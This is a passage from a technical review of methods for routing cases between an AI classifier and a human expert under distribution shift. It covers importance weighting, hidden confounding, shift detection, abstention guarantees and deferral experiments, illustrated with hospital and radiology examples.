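which is zero if the doctor and the policy disagree. Under covariate shift, this multiplies the case-mix weight w(x). Suppose doctors admitted 20% of the patients with some set of features, and such patients are now three times as common. A policy that admits them all gives each admitted patient in the archive a weight of 3 · (1 / 0.2) = 15, and those sent home a weight of 0.

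Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, worked out how to estimate a policy's value in this setting. Averaging the weighted outcomes is valid but noisy. Fitting a model f(a, x) of the expected outcome and applying it to new patients is steadier, but wrong if the model is wrong. Their estimator combines the two:

value = average over new patients of f(π(x), x) + average over historical patients of w(x) · v(a, x) · (Y − f(a, x))

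The outcome model makes the prediction, and its weighted errors on historical patients correct it. If the model is right, its errors average to zero under any weights, and if the weights are right, the correction cancels the model's errors. The estimate therefore converges to the true value if either the model or the weights are right, a property called double robustness.

The older doubly robust estimator, which leaves out w(x), loses its double robustness when the case mix changes and works only if the outcome model is right. This matters even in randomised trials, where the experimenter knows P(a | x) exactly. That is normally enough, but w(x) still has to be estimated from data.

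Kato and colleagues assume that both weights have upper limits, which means that every kind of new patient must have occurred before and doctors must sometimes have chosen each action that the policy might choose. With enough data, and if the estimates of the components converge reasonably fast, the gap between the learned policy and the best one available shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The constant of proportionality depends on the square of the combined weight, so a patient with a weight of 15 adds 225 times as much to the variance as a patient with a weight of 1 and equally variable outcomes.

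They tested the method on standard classification datasets, hiding the reward of every action except the one taken. In one test on satellite images, the policy learned with the combined method earned an average reward of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the outcome model alone and 0.42 for weighting alone. The combined method also earned the most in the other policy-learning tests they report. When the task was to estimate a fixed policy's value, one version of pure weighting was the most accurate on some satellite-image tests but among the worst on a dataset of vehicles, so weighting alone is risky.

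Their policies always choose an action themselves, but deferral is easy to add. If the policy defers a patient, the doctor decides, and the archive contains the outcomes of doctors' decisions. The hospital can reweight those outcomes by w(x) alone. Deferral is therefore the easiest option to evaluate, as long as doctors treat deferred patients the way they treated patients before.

### What the doctor saw and the archive left out

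Using the choice weight assumes that doctors treating patients with the same recorded features chose at random, or at least for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This is often false. For example, a doctor may admit a patient who looks short of breath without anyone recording it. An unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome is called a hidden confounder.

Take patients with identical records, half of whom look ill. Doctors admit 80% of those who look ill and 20% of the rest.

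| | Recovery if admitted | Recovery at home |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 80% | 60% |
| Looks well | 98% | 96% |
| All patients, true value | 89% | 78% |
| All patients, as the archive suggests | 83.6% | 88.8% |

Admission helps both groups, but it looks harmful in the archive because most of the admitted patients looked ill. A policy learned with choice weights would send everyone home, with an estimated recovery rate of 88.8% but an actual rate of 78%. Deferring every case to the doctors would give a recovery rate of 86.2%. More data wouldn't fix the error, because it comes from a missing variable.

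Deferral is attractive here because the doctor can see what the archive left out. To decide when to defer, the developers have to assume a limit on how much the hidden factor matters. A common choice is the marginal sensitivity model, in which knowing the hidden factor changes the odds of each action by at most a factor of Λ. In the example, the odds of admission are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for patients who look ill, and 1 to 4 for the rest, so Λ is 4. With that limit, the archive is consistent with a recovery rate of 59% to 90% if everyone is admitted, and 72% to 93% if everyone goes home.

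*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that defers whenever the range for the difference between the two actions includes zero, as it does here. The range also widens where the archive has few similar patients. This makes the rule useful under covariate shift, because a new kind of patient should get a wide range and go to the doctor. In a test on data from a programme for premature infants, with one variable hidden, both sources of uncertainty mattered for deciding whom to defer. But the rule defers the same cases however good or bad the doctor is.

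Gao and Yin's 2023 method takes the doctor's results into account. It keeps the choice weights but treats them as uncertain. With Λ = 4, the true chance of admission for each patient in the example lies between 20% and 80%, so an admitted patient's weight lies between 1.25 and 5. The method searches for the deferral policy that does best under the least favourable weights in that range.

In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) instead turn the outcome ranges into costs and train a router with a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

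| Option | Cost | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Highest plausible recovery at home minus lowest if admitted | 0.93 − 0.59 = 0.34 |
| Send home | Highest plausible recovery if admitted minus lowest at home | 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 |
| Defer | Lowest plausible recovery under the action the doctor rejected, minus the recorded outcome | −0.21 on average |

Deferral has the lowest loss, so the router defers. The hospital gets 86.2%, which is worse than the 89% from admitting everyone but much better than the 78% from trusting the archive. The deferral loss includes the recorded outcome, so it is lower where doctors did better. The router therefore learns from the doctors' record as well as its own uncertainty.

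In a simulation, their method beat the human at every value of Λ they tried, while Gao and Yin's did so only when the assumed Λ was near the true one. This matters because Λ can't be determined from the data. In a second test, on the premature-infant data, they simulated an expert who was perfect on 59% of cases, and their router performed best when it deferred about 60% of cases.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that one patient's recorded outcome is partly luck, which makes the deferral cost noisy. They base the probability of deferral on how much the two ranges overlap, which in the example is about half of their combined width, and report better results on synthetic and partly synthetic data. However, leaving out the recorded outcome removes the most direct evidence of how well the doctor did with similar patients.

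Neither Ghoummaid and Shalit nor Li, Liu and colleagues model a change in the case mix. Adding the weights w(x) would correct for a change in the recorded features, but only if the hidden factor is as common as before among patients with the same record. Suppose 80% of the new patients look ill instead of 50%, with no change in their records. Every w(x) is then 1, and the estimated recovery rate under deferral, based on the archive, is still 86.2%. The actual rate would be 80.1%, even though the doctors treat each patient as before. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method also can't handle a different doctor, or one whose behaviour changes once the system is in use.

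### Learning for the worst case

If P(y | x) may change, old outcomes can't show by how much, and weights based on x don't correct for the change. Distributionally robust learning instead chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the changes the developer considers plausible.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that this caution belongs only where it is needed. New features are visible, so developers can correct for a change in P(x) directly. Earlier methods guarded against the worst joint change in features and outcomes, including changes in the case mix that the data would have ruled out, and so were more cautious than necessary. Wang and colleagues hold P(x) fixed and define a policy's value as

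V(π) = average over x of the lowest expected outcome of π(x) under any Q(y | x) within distance δ of P(y | x)

with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As in Kato and colleagues' work, the shortfall from the best available policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The method still needs overlap in the actions and no hidden confounding.

In the hospital example, the formula's two possible actions are "the AI decides" and "the radiologist decides." With δ = 0.05, an accuracy of 95% can fall to about 87%, and one of 90% to about 79%. If the same δ applies to both readers, then with unlimited human time every film goes to the same reader as before, because the calculation lowers both accuracies without changing which is higher. If the developers believe that only the AI can get worse, the AI's worst case on A films is 87% against the radiologist's unchanged 90%, and the router defers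 every film. The data don't determine which assumption is right. The decision to defer more comes from the developers' belief that people adapt to change better than the AI does, which is plausible in an outbreak but needs its own evidence.

The developer must also judge how large a change to allow. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the extra loss under the new distribution by a sum. As the allowed change grows, one main term, the distance between the new distribution and the nearest one covered, shrinks, while another, the loss added by caution, grows. Choosing the size well requires knowing roughly how large the shift will be. A developer who knows only the shift's direction can do better with another method, which sets a target for the loss and limits how fast performance worsens as conditions move away from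 the historical ones. The paper illustrates this with stock-ordering problems in which demand is likely to rise by an unknown amount. Similarly, a hospital may expect more pneumonia in winter without knowing how much more.

### Records written by an earlier router

Once a router is in use, it affects what data is available to train the next one. Under the old mix and the 20% limit, the hospital's router sent the radiologist all C films, half of the B films and no A films. A year of these records contains no human readings of A films. The radiologist's choice weight for A would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined for the same reason as the case-mix weight for children's films.

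*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes how a hospital can still use these records to compare the AI and the radiologist on deferred films. If the hospital can also run the AI on those films and knows the correct answer for each, it can average the difference in performance. In the example, the radiologist's average advantage is 17.5 points. If the case mix changes and the hospital keeps the old rule, the average rises to 20 points because more of the deferred films are of kind C, even though the advantage on each kind is unchanged. Weighting the deferred films by kind removes the effect of the changed mix.

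Sometimes the AI's answers on deferred films are also missing, for example because the owner won't release them to an auditor. The paper then uses regression discontinuity, which compares films just above the router's threshold with films just below it. If the AI's accuracy and the radiologist's accuracy each change smoothly with the router's score, a jump at the threshold is the radiologist's advantage over the AI on films there. This is useful when the radiologist's time is limited, because it shows how much a little more of that time would improve accuracy. But it applies only near the old threshold, and a large shift in the case mix can move the best threshold far from it.

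To learn about A films, the hospital has to send some of them to the radiologist. Suppose the router defers a random 2% of the films it would otherwise keep, and records that probability. Under the old mix, 1,000 films a day yield 14 readings of A, each with a choice weight of 50. A month yields about 420, enough to estimate the radiologist's accuracy on A to within about 3 percentage points. If the radiologist's reading counts as the decision, this adds about two errors per 1,000 films, partly because the radiologist is weaker on A and partly because the readings displace B films. If the AI's answer stands and the radiologist's reading is only recorded, the increase is about 1.4 errors.

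*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* calls random decisions impractical for deferral. That objection is strong when randomizing would give the AI films that a person ought to read, but much weaker when it would only send a person a few extra films. The hospital needs only the extra films, because it can run the AI on every film anyway. Random deferral also avoids the hidden confounding in the doctors' archive, since the router acts only on recorded features and known probabilities. This advantage disappears if radiologists start choosing extra films themselves, so the records should mark which films the router sent and which ones someone chose.

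## What unlabelled new cases can reveal and guarantee

A hospital sees new films as soon as patients arrive, but it may wait weeks for the diagnoses that show whether the AI and the radiologist were right. In the meantime, it can compare the new films with the historical ones. The comparison can show that the case mix has changed, and sometimes that the change is likely to cause errors. With further assumptions, the comparison can also support a guarantee about the AI's error rate on new films.

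### Detecting a change in the mix

The simplest tests check whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. For a single number, such as a film's average brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. For whole images, developers can train a classifier to tell old films from new ones and check whether it beats chance on films it wasn't trained on. To set the alarm threshold, they can repeatedly shuffle the "old" and "new" labels and rerun the test to see how large the result gets by chance.

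Large changes are easy to detect. In the running example, the share of films from patients with lung scars (kind C) rises from 10% to 30%. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm whenever at least 10 of 50 new films are of kind C. It will get a false alarm about 2% of the time under the old mix and detect the new mix 96% of the time.

Such an alarm doesn't show what kind of change occurred. In the earlier outbreak example, the share of films with a faint shadow would double from 12.5% to 25%, so a test could detect the outbreak. But the films alone would not show that the same shadow now means pneumonia three times as often. Ginsberg (2023) points out in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* that nobody can identify a change in P(y | x) from features alone.

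### Why many detected shifts are harmless

Ginsberg trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then blacked out the corners of the test images. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.1%, probably because the digits are in the middle of the image. But a test of average brightness detected the change 98% of the time, with only ten images from each set. A hospital whose two scanners leave different marks at the edge of the film would get similarly pointless alarms. With enough films, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, and staff who get many such alarms may stop responding to them.

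The old deferral rule can remain the best one even after a shift that lowers accuracy, as in the mining-town example with unlimited human time. The tests below are designed to detect falls in the classifier's accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to investigate the router but doesn't prove that it is misrouting films.

### Testing for harmful shift

Ginsberg calls a shift harmful if several models all do well on the historical cases but disagree with each other more often on the new ones. The historical data then don't settle what the right answers on the new cases are. Ginsberg's test, the Detectron, looks for such models directly:

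1. Take the deployed classifier, its historical training films and a small set of m new films without diagnoses.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier to keep giving the right diagnosis on the historical films but a different diagnosis from the original on the new ones.
3. Set aside the new films on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest, up to a total of five. Record the share of new films on which any copy disagrees.
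4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, replacing the new films with m historical films that the classifier never saw in training. Raise an alarm if the share for the new films exceeds 95% of these results.

In step 2, the training loss is the ordinary loss on the historical films plus 1/(m + 1) times a disagreement loss on the new ones. The disagreement loss is smallest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over every diagnosis except the one the original model gave. With this weight, disagreeing on all m new films counts slightly less than getting one more historical film right, so sacrificing accuracy on the historical films generally doesn't reduce the total loss.

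A second version, which compares the uncertainty of the averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements, was more powerful overall. The table compares its detection rates on three natural shifts, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with those of the best earlier method for each sample size.

| Shift | Classifier's performance, old / new | Detectron, 10 / 50 new cases | Best earlier method, 10 / 50 new cases |
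|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected again by a similar process | 87% / 77% accuracy | 35% / 92% | 33% / 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 93% / 81% accuracy | 97% / 100% | 42% / 89% |
| Heart patients from other countries | 88% / 70% ranking score | 45% / 100% | 15% / 98% |

The advantage was largest with ten cases from another hospital or country, when an early warning is most useful. But the test depends on when training stops. A large network can eventually learn to disagree on every film, and the test then can't tell new films from old. A model that is too simple may be unable to disagree even where the historical data leave the answer open. The test also needs the historical films and extra training every time the hospital runs it.

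Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, removed both practical burdens. Their method, D3M, gives the network's last layer a probability distribution over its outputs, so developers can sample many variants of the predictions without retraining. For each variant, D3M measures the share of new films on which it differs from the average prediction. It then compares the largest such share with the same figure for held-out historical films.

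They tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients of other ages, performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change, as did every other method they tried. D3M was erratic on small samples. With 20 heart patients, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. Their comparison with the Detectron seems to favour D3M, because the Detectron's figures are identical to those Ginsberg reported for the weaker version at a 5% false-alarm rate, while D3M ran at 10%.

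A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a sequential test, which continues until the evidence shows that the error has risen too far above its normal level. The test is designed to detect such a rise quickly while limiting the probability of a false alarm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses what to do after detecting a rise. Its tests estimate the model's current performance without current labels, and how much performance would recover if engineers repaired each problem they had found.

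All these methods monitor a model, and none shows whether the radiologist is less accurate on the new films. Developers could in principle apply the Detectron's idea to the router by training alternative routers that do equally well on historical films but send the new ones to different readers. The children's films (kind D) have no historical counterpart, so the alternatives could route them differently without doing worse on historical films, and the test should raise an alarm.

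### Why a steady deferral rate proves little

The hospital can calculate its deferral rate every day without any diagnoses, but it can't use the rate alone to tell whether the policy still works, because accuracy can change while the rate stays the same. Suppose kind A consists of two equally common subtypes that the router treats alike, and the AI is right on 99% of the easy subtype and 91% of the hard one, for an accuracy of 95% on A. If the new cases include three easy films for every hard one, accuracy on A rises to 97%. If that ratio is reversed, it falls to 93%. The deferral rate is the same in both cases because the router still leaves every A film to the AI.

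If the router adjusts its threshold to fill the radiologist's time, it will defer 20% of the films whatever they look like, so a steady deferral rate is guaranteed and carries no information. If human time is unlimited, the rate can change, but a change doesn't prove that the router is failing, because even the best rule defers more films once the mining town's patients arrive.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that, in general, new cases without outcomes are enough to estimate coverage but not error. To measure the error directly, the hospital has to obtain diagnoses for a random sample of the films the AI kept. About 200 diagnoses would give the AI's accuracy on these films to within 3 percentage points, and about 1,800 would give it to within 1 point.

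### Guarantees under any shift

If the AI has to decide every film, nobody can guarantee its accuracy under an arbitrary shift, because the new films might all be of a kind it has never seen. A guarantee becomes possible if the AI may abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 as PQ learning, where P is the distribution of historical cases and Q is the distribution of new ones.

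The learner gets historical cases with outcomes and new cases without them. For any small ε, with enough data and with high probability, it must produce a classifier that meets two conditions:

P_new(the classifier answers and is wrong) ≤ ε

P_old(the classifier abstains) ≤ ε

Either condition is trivial to meet alone, because a classifier that always abstains makes no errors and one that always answers never abstains. The limit on abstention applies to the historical cases, although the hospital cares about the new ones. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a limit on the new cases is impossible in general, because they may have nothing in common with the historical ones. The more the two distributions overlap, the more the limit on historical cases also restricts abstention on new ones.

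In the hospital with a new children's ward, kinds A, B and C have weights of at most 2.7. If the classifier abstains on 1% of historical films, its abstentions on these kinds make up at most 2.7% of all new films. Children's films add another 10%, so the classifier answers at least 87.3% of the new films.

Ginsberg built the Detectron from the original algorithm, Rejectron. Rejectron starts with a classifier that fits the historical cases, then looks for others that fit them equally well but give different answers on many new cases. The system abstains on any new case where one of these disagrees with the starting classifier.

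This works because the true rule also fits the historical cases. If the starting classifier were wrong on many of the new cases it still answered, the true rule would disagree with it on exactly those cases, and the search would not have ended. The system also abstains on few historical cases, because the search needs only a few alternatives and they agree with the starting classifier there. Under the algorithm's assumptions, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) gives an error below 2ε* on the new cases and an abstention rate below ε* on the old ones, for a particular value ε*.

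Those assumptions are demanding, because in the basic setting the features must determine the outcome completely and the true rule must belong to a known family. Chest X-rays are often ambiguous, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. Searching through all the classifiers that fit the data can also take too long. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) presents the first complete algorithms that stay efficient with many features, for simple families such as halfspaces, which split the cases with a single flat boundary.

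In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended the idea to sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment. Their system learns from an expert's recorded actions in one setting. In the new setting, it is given the situations the expert encountered but not the expert's actions. It follows one learned policy as long as a small set of alternative policies agrees with it, and stops at the first disagreement.

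Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require an amount of data proportional to the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues avoid this by checking the sequence as a whole. If K alternatives and one further policy are all drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the further policy has at most a 1 in K + 1 chance of being the only one to disagree first. The number of alternatives needed therefore doesn't depend on how long the treatment lasts.

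PQ learning treats abstention as the safe option. For a deferral policy, this holds only if the radiologist does better than the AI on the deferred cases, and the theory doesn't address whether that is true.

### Weighted conformal methods

Conformal methods use held-out historical cases to choose a threshold so that a stated error limit holds on average for new cases from the same distribution. They don't require the model to be right or the features to determine the outcome. Under covariate shift, the weighted versions count each held-out case according to its importance weight, so they need overlap and good estimates of the weights.

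Liu and colleagues note that the standard weighted methods control an average over all new cases, which can hide a high error rate among the cases the AI decides. If the AI decides 20% of the films and its mistakes make up 3% of all films, it is wrong on 15% of those it decides. Some newer methods control the error among the AI's own decisions, even under shift, but don't guarantee how many decisions the AI will make.

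A promise about error alone is easy to keep. If the hospital promises that the AI will be wrong on at most 10% of the films it decides, the router can meet that limit by giving the AI a few very clear films and deferring the rest, which leaves the radiologist with nearly all the work.

### Promising both error and coverage

Liu and colleagues therefore study a guarantee with two parts. The AI must decide at least a share β of the new cases, and at most a share α of those decisions may be wrong. Their procedure either certifies one router threshold from a list fixed in advance or certifies none, and the probability of a false certificate must not exceed δ.

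Some coverage promises are impossible to keep however much data the hospital has. Coverage is highest when the AI decides the films on which it errs least, then adds harder ones until its average error reaches α. The AI errs on 5% of A films, 20% of B and 40% of C. With α at 10%, the AI could decide all of A, all of B and half of C before the mix changed, or 95% of all films. Afterwards it could decide all of A and two thirds of B, or 60%. The hospital could therefore no longer keep a promise of 70% coverage, even though the AI is as accurate on each kind of film as before.

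The amount of data needed depends on the slack s, which is the gap between the highest possible coverage and the promised β. It also depends on κ, the amount by which the AI's error on the last films added exceeds α. If the weights are known, the following amounts are enough, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

historical cases with outcomes: β / (κ · s)²

new cases without outcomes: β / s²

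Checking coverage uses the new cases, since it only requires counting how many films the router would keep. Checking error requires outcomes, which the new cases lack, so it must use reweighted historical films. The error check also needs more films, because the AI's error is only slightly below the limit when coverage is close to its maximum.

κ is 0.1 in the hospital after the change because the last films added are of kind B. A promise of 50% coverage leaves a slack of 0.1, and the formulas give 5,000 historical films and 50 new ones. Raising the promise to 55% halves the slack and increases the numbers to 22,000 and 220. These numbers are useful only for comparison because of the omitted factors. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a wide range of promises, no procedure can succeed with substantially less data.

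### When nobody knows the weights

If the hospital knows only that the weights have some upper limit, no procedure works in all cases. Liu and colleagues prove this using pairs of subtypes like those within kind A, with one easier than the other. After the shift, one member of each pair is half as common as before and the other is one and a half times as common. The AI's error falls if the easier subtypes have become more common and rises if the harder ones have.

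In one version of the construction, the promise is at most 50% error and at least 50% coverage. At one threshold, the AI decides 56% of the cases both before and after the shift. Its error rate on the cases it decides is 48.6% before the shift and either 41.7% or 55.6% after it, and the higher rate would break the promise.

The historical films show which subtypes are hard, and the new films show which have become more common. To distinguish the two situations, the hospital needs to see the same pairs in both samples. But however many films it collects, there could be so many pairs that the samples almost never share one. The two situations then look nearly the same, and a procedure that rarely issues false certificates must often refuse to issue one even when the hospital could keep the promise.

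A guarantee therefore needs a further assumption about the weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the weight is constant within each of K groups, which the developer defines in advance. Their procedure estimates each group's weight by counting, then adds a safety margin to the error test to allow for mistakes in those estimates. It certifies any threshold that passes both the error test and the coverage test, and if several pass, it chooses the one with the highest confirmed coverage.

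### The audit and a test on real questions

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. They also tried methods that are not guaranteed to meet the double promise.

| Method | Settings with a certificate | Settings with statistically significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
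| Estimates used without a safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |
| Error test without a coverage test | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal method | 40 | 40 |
| Worst-case method | 0 | 0 |

Neither version of the certificate was wrong in any run. The weighted conformal method's failures don't contradict its theory, which guarantees something different, but they show that it is risky to rely on the method for the guarantee the certificate provides.

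Estimating the weights greatly increases the number of cases needed. In one setting, the version with known weights needed 16,384 cases to certify every time, and the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Part of this 64-fold difference comes from other details of the two implementations. Using more groups also increases the number of cases needed. With about a million cases, the procedure certified in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and never with 16 or more. A developer who uses few groups needs fewer cases but has to assume that very different cases became more or less common by the same factor. When Liu and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by making harder cases more common within a group, the procedure issued false certificates.

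A test on real data used SQuAD and NewsQA, two sets of questions that a model answers by finding a passage in a text. SQuAD supplied the historical cases and NewsQA, which is based on news articles, the new ones. The promise was at most 10% error and at least 60% coverage. The procedure, which used no correct answers from NewsQA, refused in all 1,000 runs for each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

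The correct answers later supported the refusals to issue a certificate. With 10% error allowed, the estimated maximum coverage was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. With 20% allowed, DeepSeek reached only 52.5%. By contrast, the method without a safety margin issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and Llama's actual error in those runs was 27.8%.

The refusals alone would have been weak evidence, because a procedure that certifies only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings will refuse most promises, including many the operator could keep. The real-data test also included no promise that could be kept, so it doesn't show that the procedure can certify one outside a simulation.

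After a refusal, the operator can see whether the error test or the coverage test failed, and may be able to pass it with more historical outcomes or more new cases. More data won't help if the promise is impossible to keep. The hospital that promised 70% coverage before the mining town's patients arrived must either lower the coverage to 60%, raise the permitted error to 11.4%, or find a better classifier.

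## Simulated tests of sending unfamiliar cases to a human

Reweighting and certificates both rely on historical cases that resemble the new ones. When there are none, as with the children's films in the hospital example, developers can take the simpler precaution of sending every unfamiliar case to a human. To do this, they place an out-of-distribution detector, a model that flags cases unlike the historical ones, in front of the router. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and De-Arteaga, 2023) tested this arrangement under covariate shift on synthetic data, images of digits and sentences labelled by real people.

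Sending unfamiliar cases to a human makes sense only if people handle them better than the AI does. As evidence that they do, Gao and colleagues cite a study in which four-year-olds outperformed an image-recognition model on out-of-distribution images, but this is weak support for the same claim about radiologists.

### How the system works

The system learns from records that show only the outcome of the action a person took, like the hospital's archive of admission decisions. It has a policy π, which chooses actions for the AI, and a router, which gives each case a probability d(x) of going to the human. Training adjusts both together to maximise

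Σ over historical cases of d(x) · (Y − c) + (1 − d(x)) · [π(a | x) / P(a | x)] · Y

Here a is the action the person took, Y the reward that followed, c the cost of asking, and P(a | x) the estimated chance that a person would take that action. As in the admission example, only the AI's term needs a choice weight. Once the system is in use, the human decides whenever d(x) is above 0.5. An earlier paper, *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021), introduced this joint training but did not account for covariate shift.

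To deal with covariate shift, Gao and colleagues leave the training unchanged and add the detector. Flagged cases go straight to the human because the router, too, would have to extrapolate on them. The router handles the rest.

The detector needs a cut-off for how unusual a case must be. In a one-class support vector machine, for example, which learns a boundary around the historical cases, the developer sets roughly what share of those cases may fall outside it. The best setting isn't obvious, because the AI may still do well on cases slightly beyond the boundary. Gao and colleagues therefore collect a small set of cases after deployment and choose the cut-off p that maximises

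Σ over tuning cases of (Y − c) if the detector flags the case at cut-off p, and otherwise the same expression as in training

This tuning needs outcomes from new cases that people have already decided, since Y is the result of a person's action. A hospital would have to let its doctors decide a batch of new cases and then wait for the results. The tuning then takes into account how well people do on the new cases. If doctors did badly on the flagged ones, a looser cut-off would give better results. The experiments don't test this, because they include no human whose accuracy falls sharply.

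Gao and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025, and its preprint record lists no journal version. The new abstract emphasises robustness to errors in the models of human behaviour and reward, and no longer mentions covariate shift. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, a related paper by Gao and Yin, addresses hidden confounding rather than covariate shift. The experiments below come from the 2023 version of the first paper.

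### A shift that grows step by step

In the synthetic test, each case has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and two possible actions. The first action has an average reward of x₁ and the second has an average reward of 2x₁ + x₂, so the second is better whenever x₁ + x₂ is above zero. The simulated human ignores x₂ and chooses partly at random, leaning towards the second action when x₁ is high. Both features average zero in the new cases, but x₂ averages μ in the historical ones, and the researchers raised μ from 1 to 9. At μ = 9, the second action is better in nearly every historical case but in only half of the new ones.

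| Shift μ | Human alone | AI alone | Joint system | Joint system with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 3 | 1,821 | 3,489 | 3,741 | 3,774 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 7 | 1,821 | 2,561 | 2,651 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

With the detector, the total reward was 12% higher at the largest shift and about 1% lower at the smallest. But the results varied a lot between runs, and none of the differences at the five shifts was statistically significant in the paper's tests.

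The human's total is the same in every row because the new cases and the human's behaviour never change. It seems to leave out the cost of 0.1 per case, which would reduce it to about 800. The totals imply a test size of 10,000 new cases, on which a policy that knew the true average rewards would earn about 5,640 and never need the human. The right action for each case therefore stays the same throughout the experiment. The AI loses the ability to find it, and the detector helps by giving the human some of the cases on which the AI extrapolates badly.

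Much of the result must have come from tuning the detector's cut-off. At μ = 3, only about 15% of new cases fall within the middle 95% of historical x₂ values, and about 0.1% do at μ = 5. A detector that flagged everything outside that range would leave nearly all decisions to the human at μ = 9 and earn about 1,821. The reported 2,978 is much higher, so the tuned cut-off must have been loose enough to leave many unfamiliar cases with the AI.

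Importance weighting would have been a poor replacement for the detector here. Overlap technically holds, because a normal distribution has positive density at every value, but at μ = 1 a thousand weighted historical cases would be only about as informative as 370 unweighted ones. At μ = 3, a handful of the thousand would have most of the total weight.

### Digits and annotated sentences

The digit experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Gao and colleagues trained the system on one and tested it on the other. In each run, they drew the simulated human's accuracy at random between 40% and 80% and used it for both collections, reasoning that people find both kinds of image easy. The figures below are for a cost of 0.05 per question.

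The sentences came from biomedical journals, and five crowd workers had labelled each one. The researchers created covariate shift by selecting training sentences with a probability that depended on the text's features. They varied the share of sentences used for training and set aside 150 to tune the detector.

| Test | Human alone | AI alone | Joint system | Joint system with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
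| Digits, SVHN to MNIST | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Digits, MNIST to SVHN | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Sentences, 30% for training | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |
| Sentences, 50% for training | 274 | 233 | 252 | 274 |
| Sentences, 70% for training | 118 | 113 | 111 | 118 |

When the data changed from street photographs to handwriting, the detector added 11 points to a total of 35,109, far less than the variation between runs. The most dramatic result in the paper came from the opposite change, where the joint system without the detector earned less than half of what the human earned alone. The detector closed the whole gap by sending every image to the human.

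The router failed badly in that test. The human's total drops by about 3,500 for each 0.05 increase in cost, so the test must have had around 70,000 images. That means the AI got about 9% of them right, no better than guessing among ten digits. Yet if the deferred images were typical, the joint system sent only about 37% of all images to the human. The router had learned on MNIST where the AI did well, and its estimates of the AI's accuracy did not fall when that accuracy collapsed.

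This result is weaker evidence for the detector. When the AI is guessing, any method that can detect the collapse will hand every case to the human, which requires no skill in choosing among cases. At a cost of 0.1, the version with the detector earned slightly less than the human alone, 39,399 against 39,553.

The sentence experiments use real annotators, so they are more informative about people. Without a shift, the joint system scored 237.5 on 300 test sentences, against 235.3 for the annotators and 231.2 for the AI, although its lead over the annotators was not statistically significant. Under the shift, it did worse than the annotators at every training size. The version with the detector again matched the annotators because it sent them essentially every sentence.

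Part of the gap at the smallest training size probably comes from having less training data rather than from the shift. If the 150 tuning sentences came from the new ones, as seems likely judging by the totals, the AI alone was right on 63% of the new sentences when trained on 30% of the data and on 75% when trained on 70%. Without a shift, it was right on 77% when trained on 70%. So most of the drop to 63% may come from training on about 300 sentences instead of about 700. The annotators' accuracy stayed between 82% and 83%, close to their accuracy without a shift, because selecting sentences by their features barely made them harder for people.

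The paper also reports the same standard error for every method at a given training size in this experiment. That is implausible, so its significance tests here deserve little trust.

### What the tuning cases could do alone

In the hardest digit test and in the sentence tests, the best policy was to use no AI. A developer with outcomes from 150 new sentences could have found this without a detector by comparing the annotators' total reward with the joint system's. The experiments include neither that comparison nor a router retrained on the tuning cases, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from detecting unfamiliar cases and how much from having recent outcomes.

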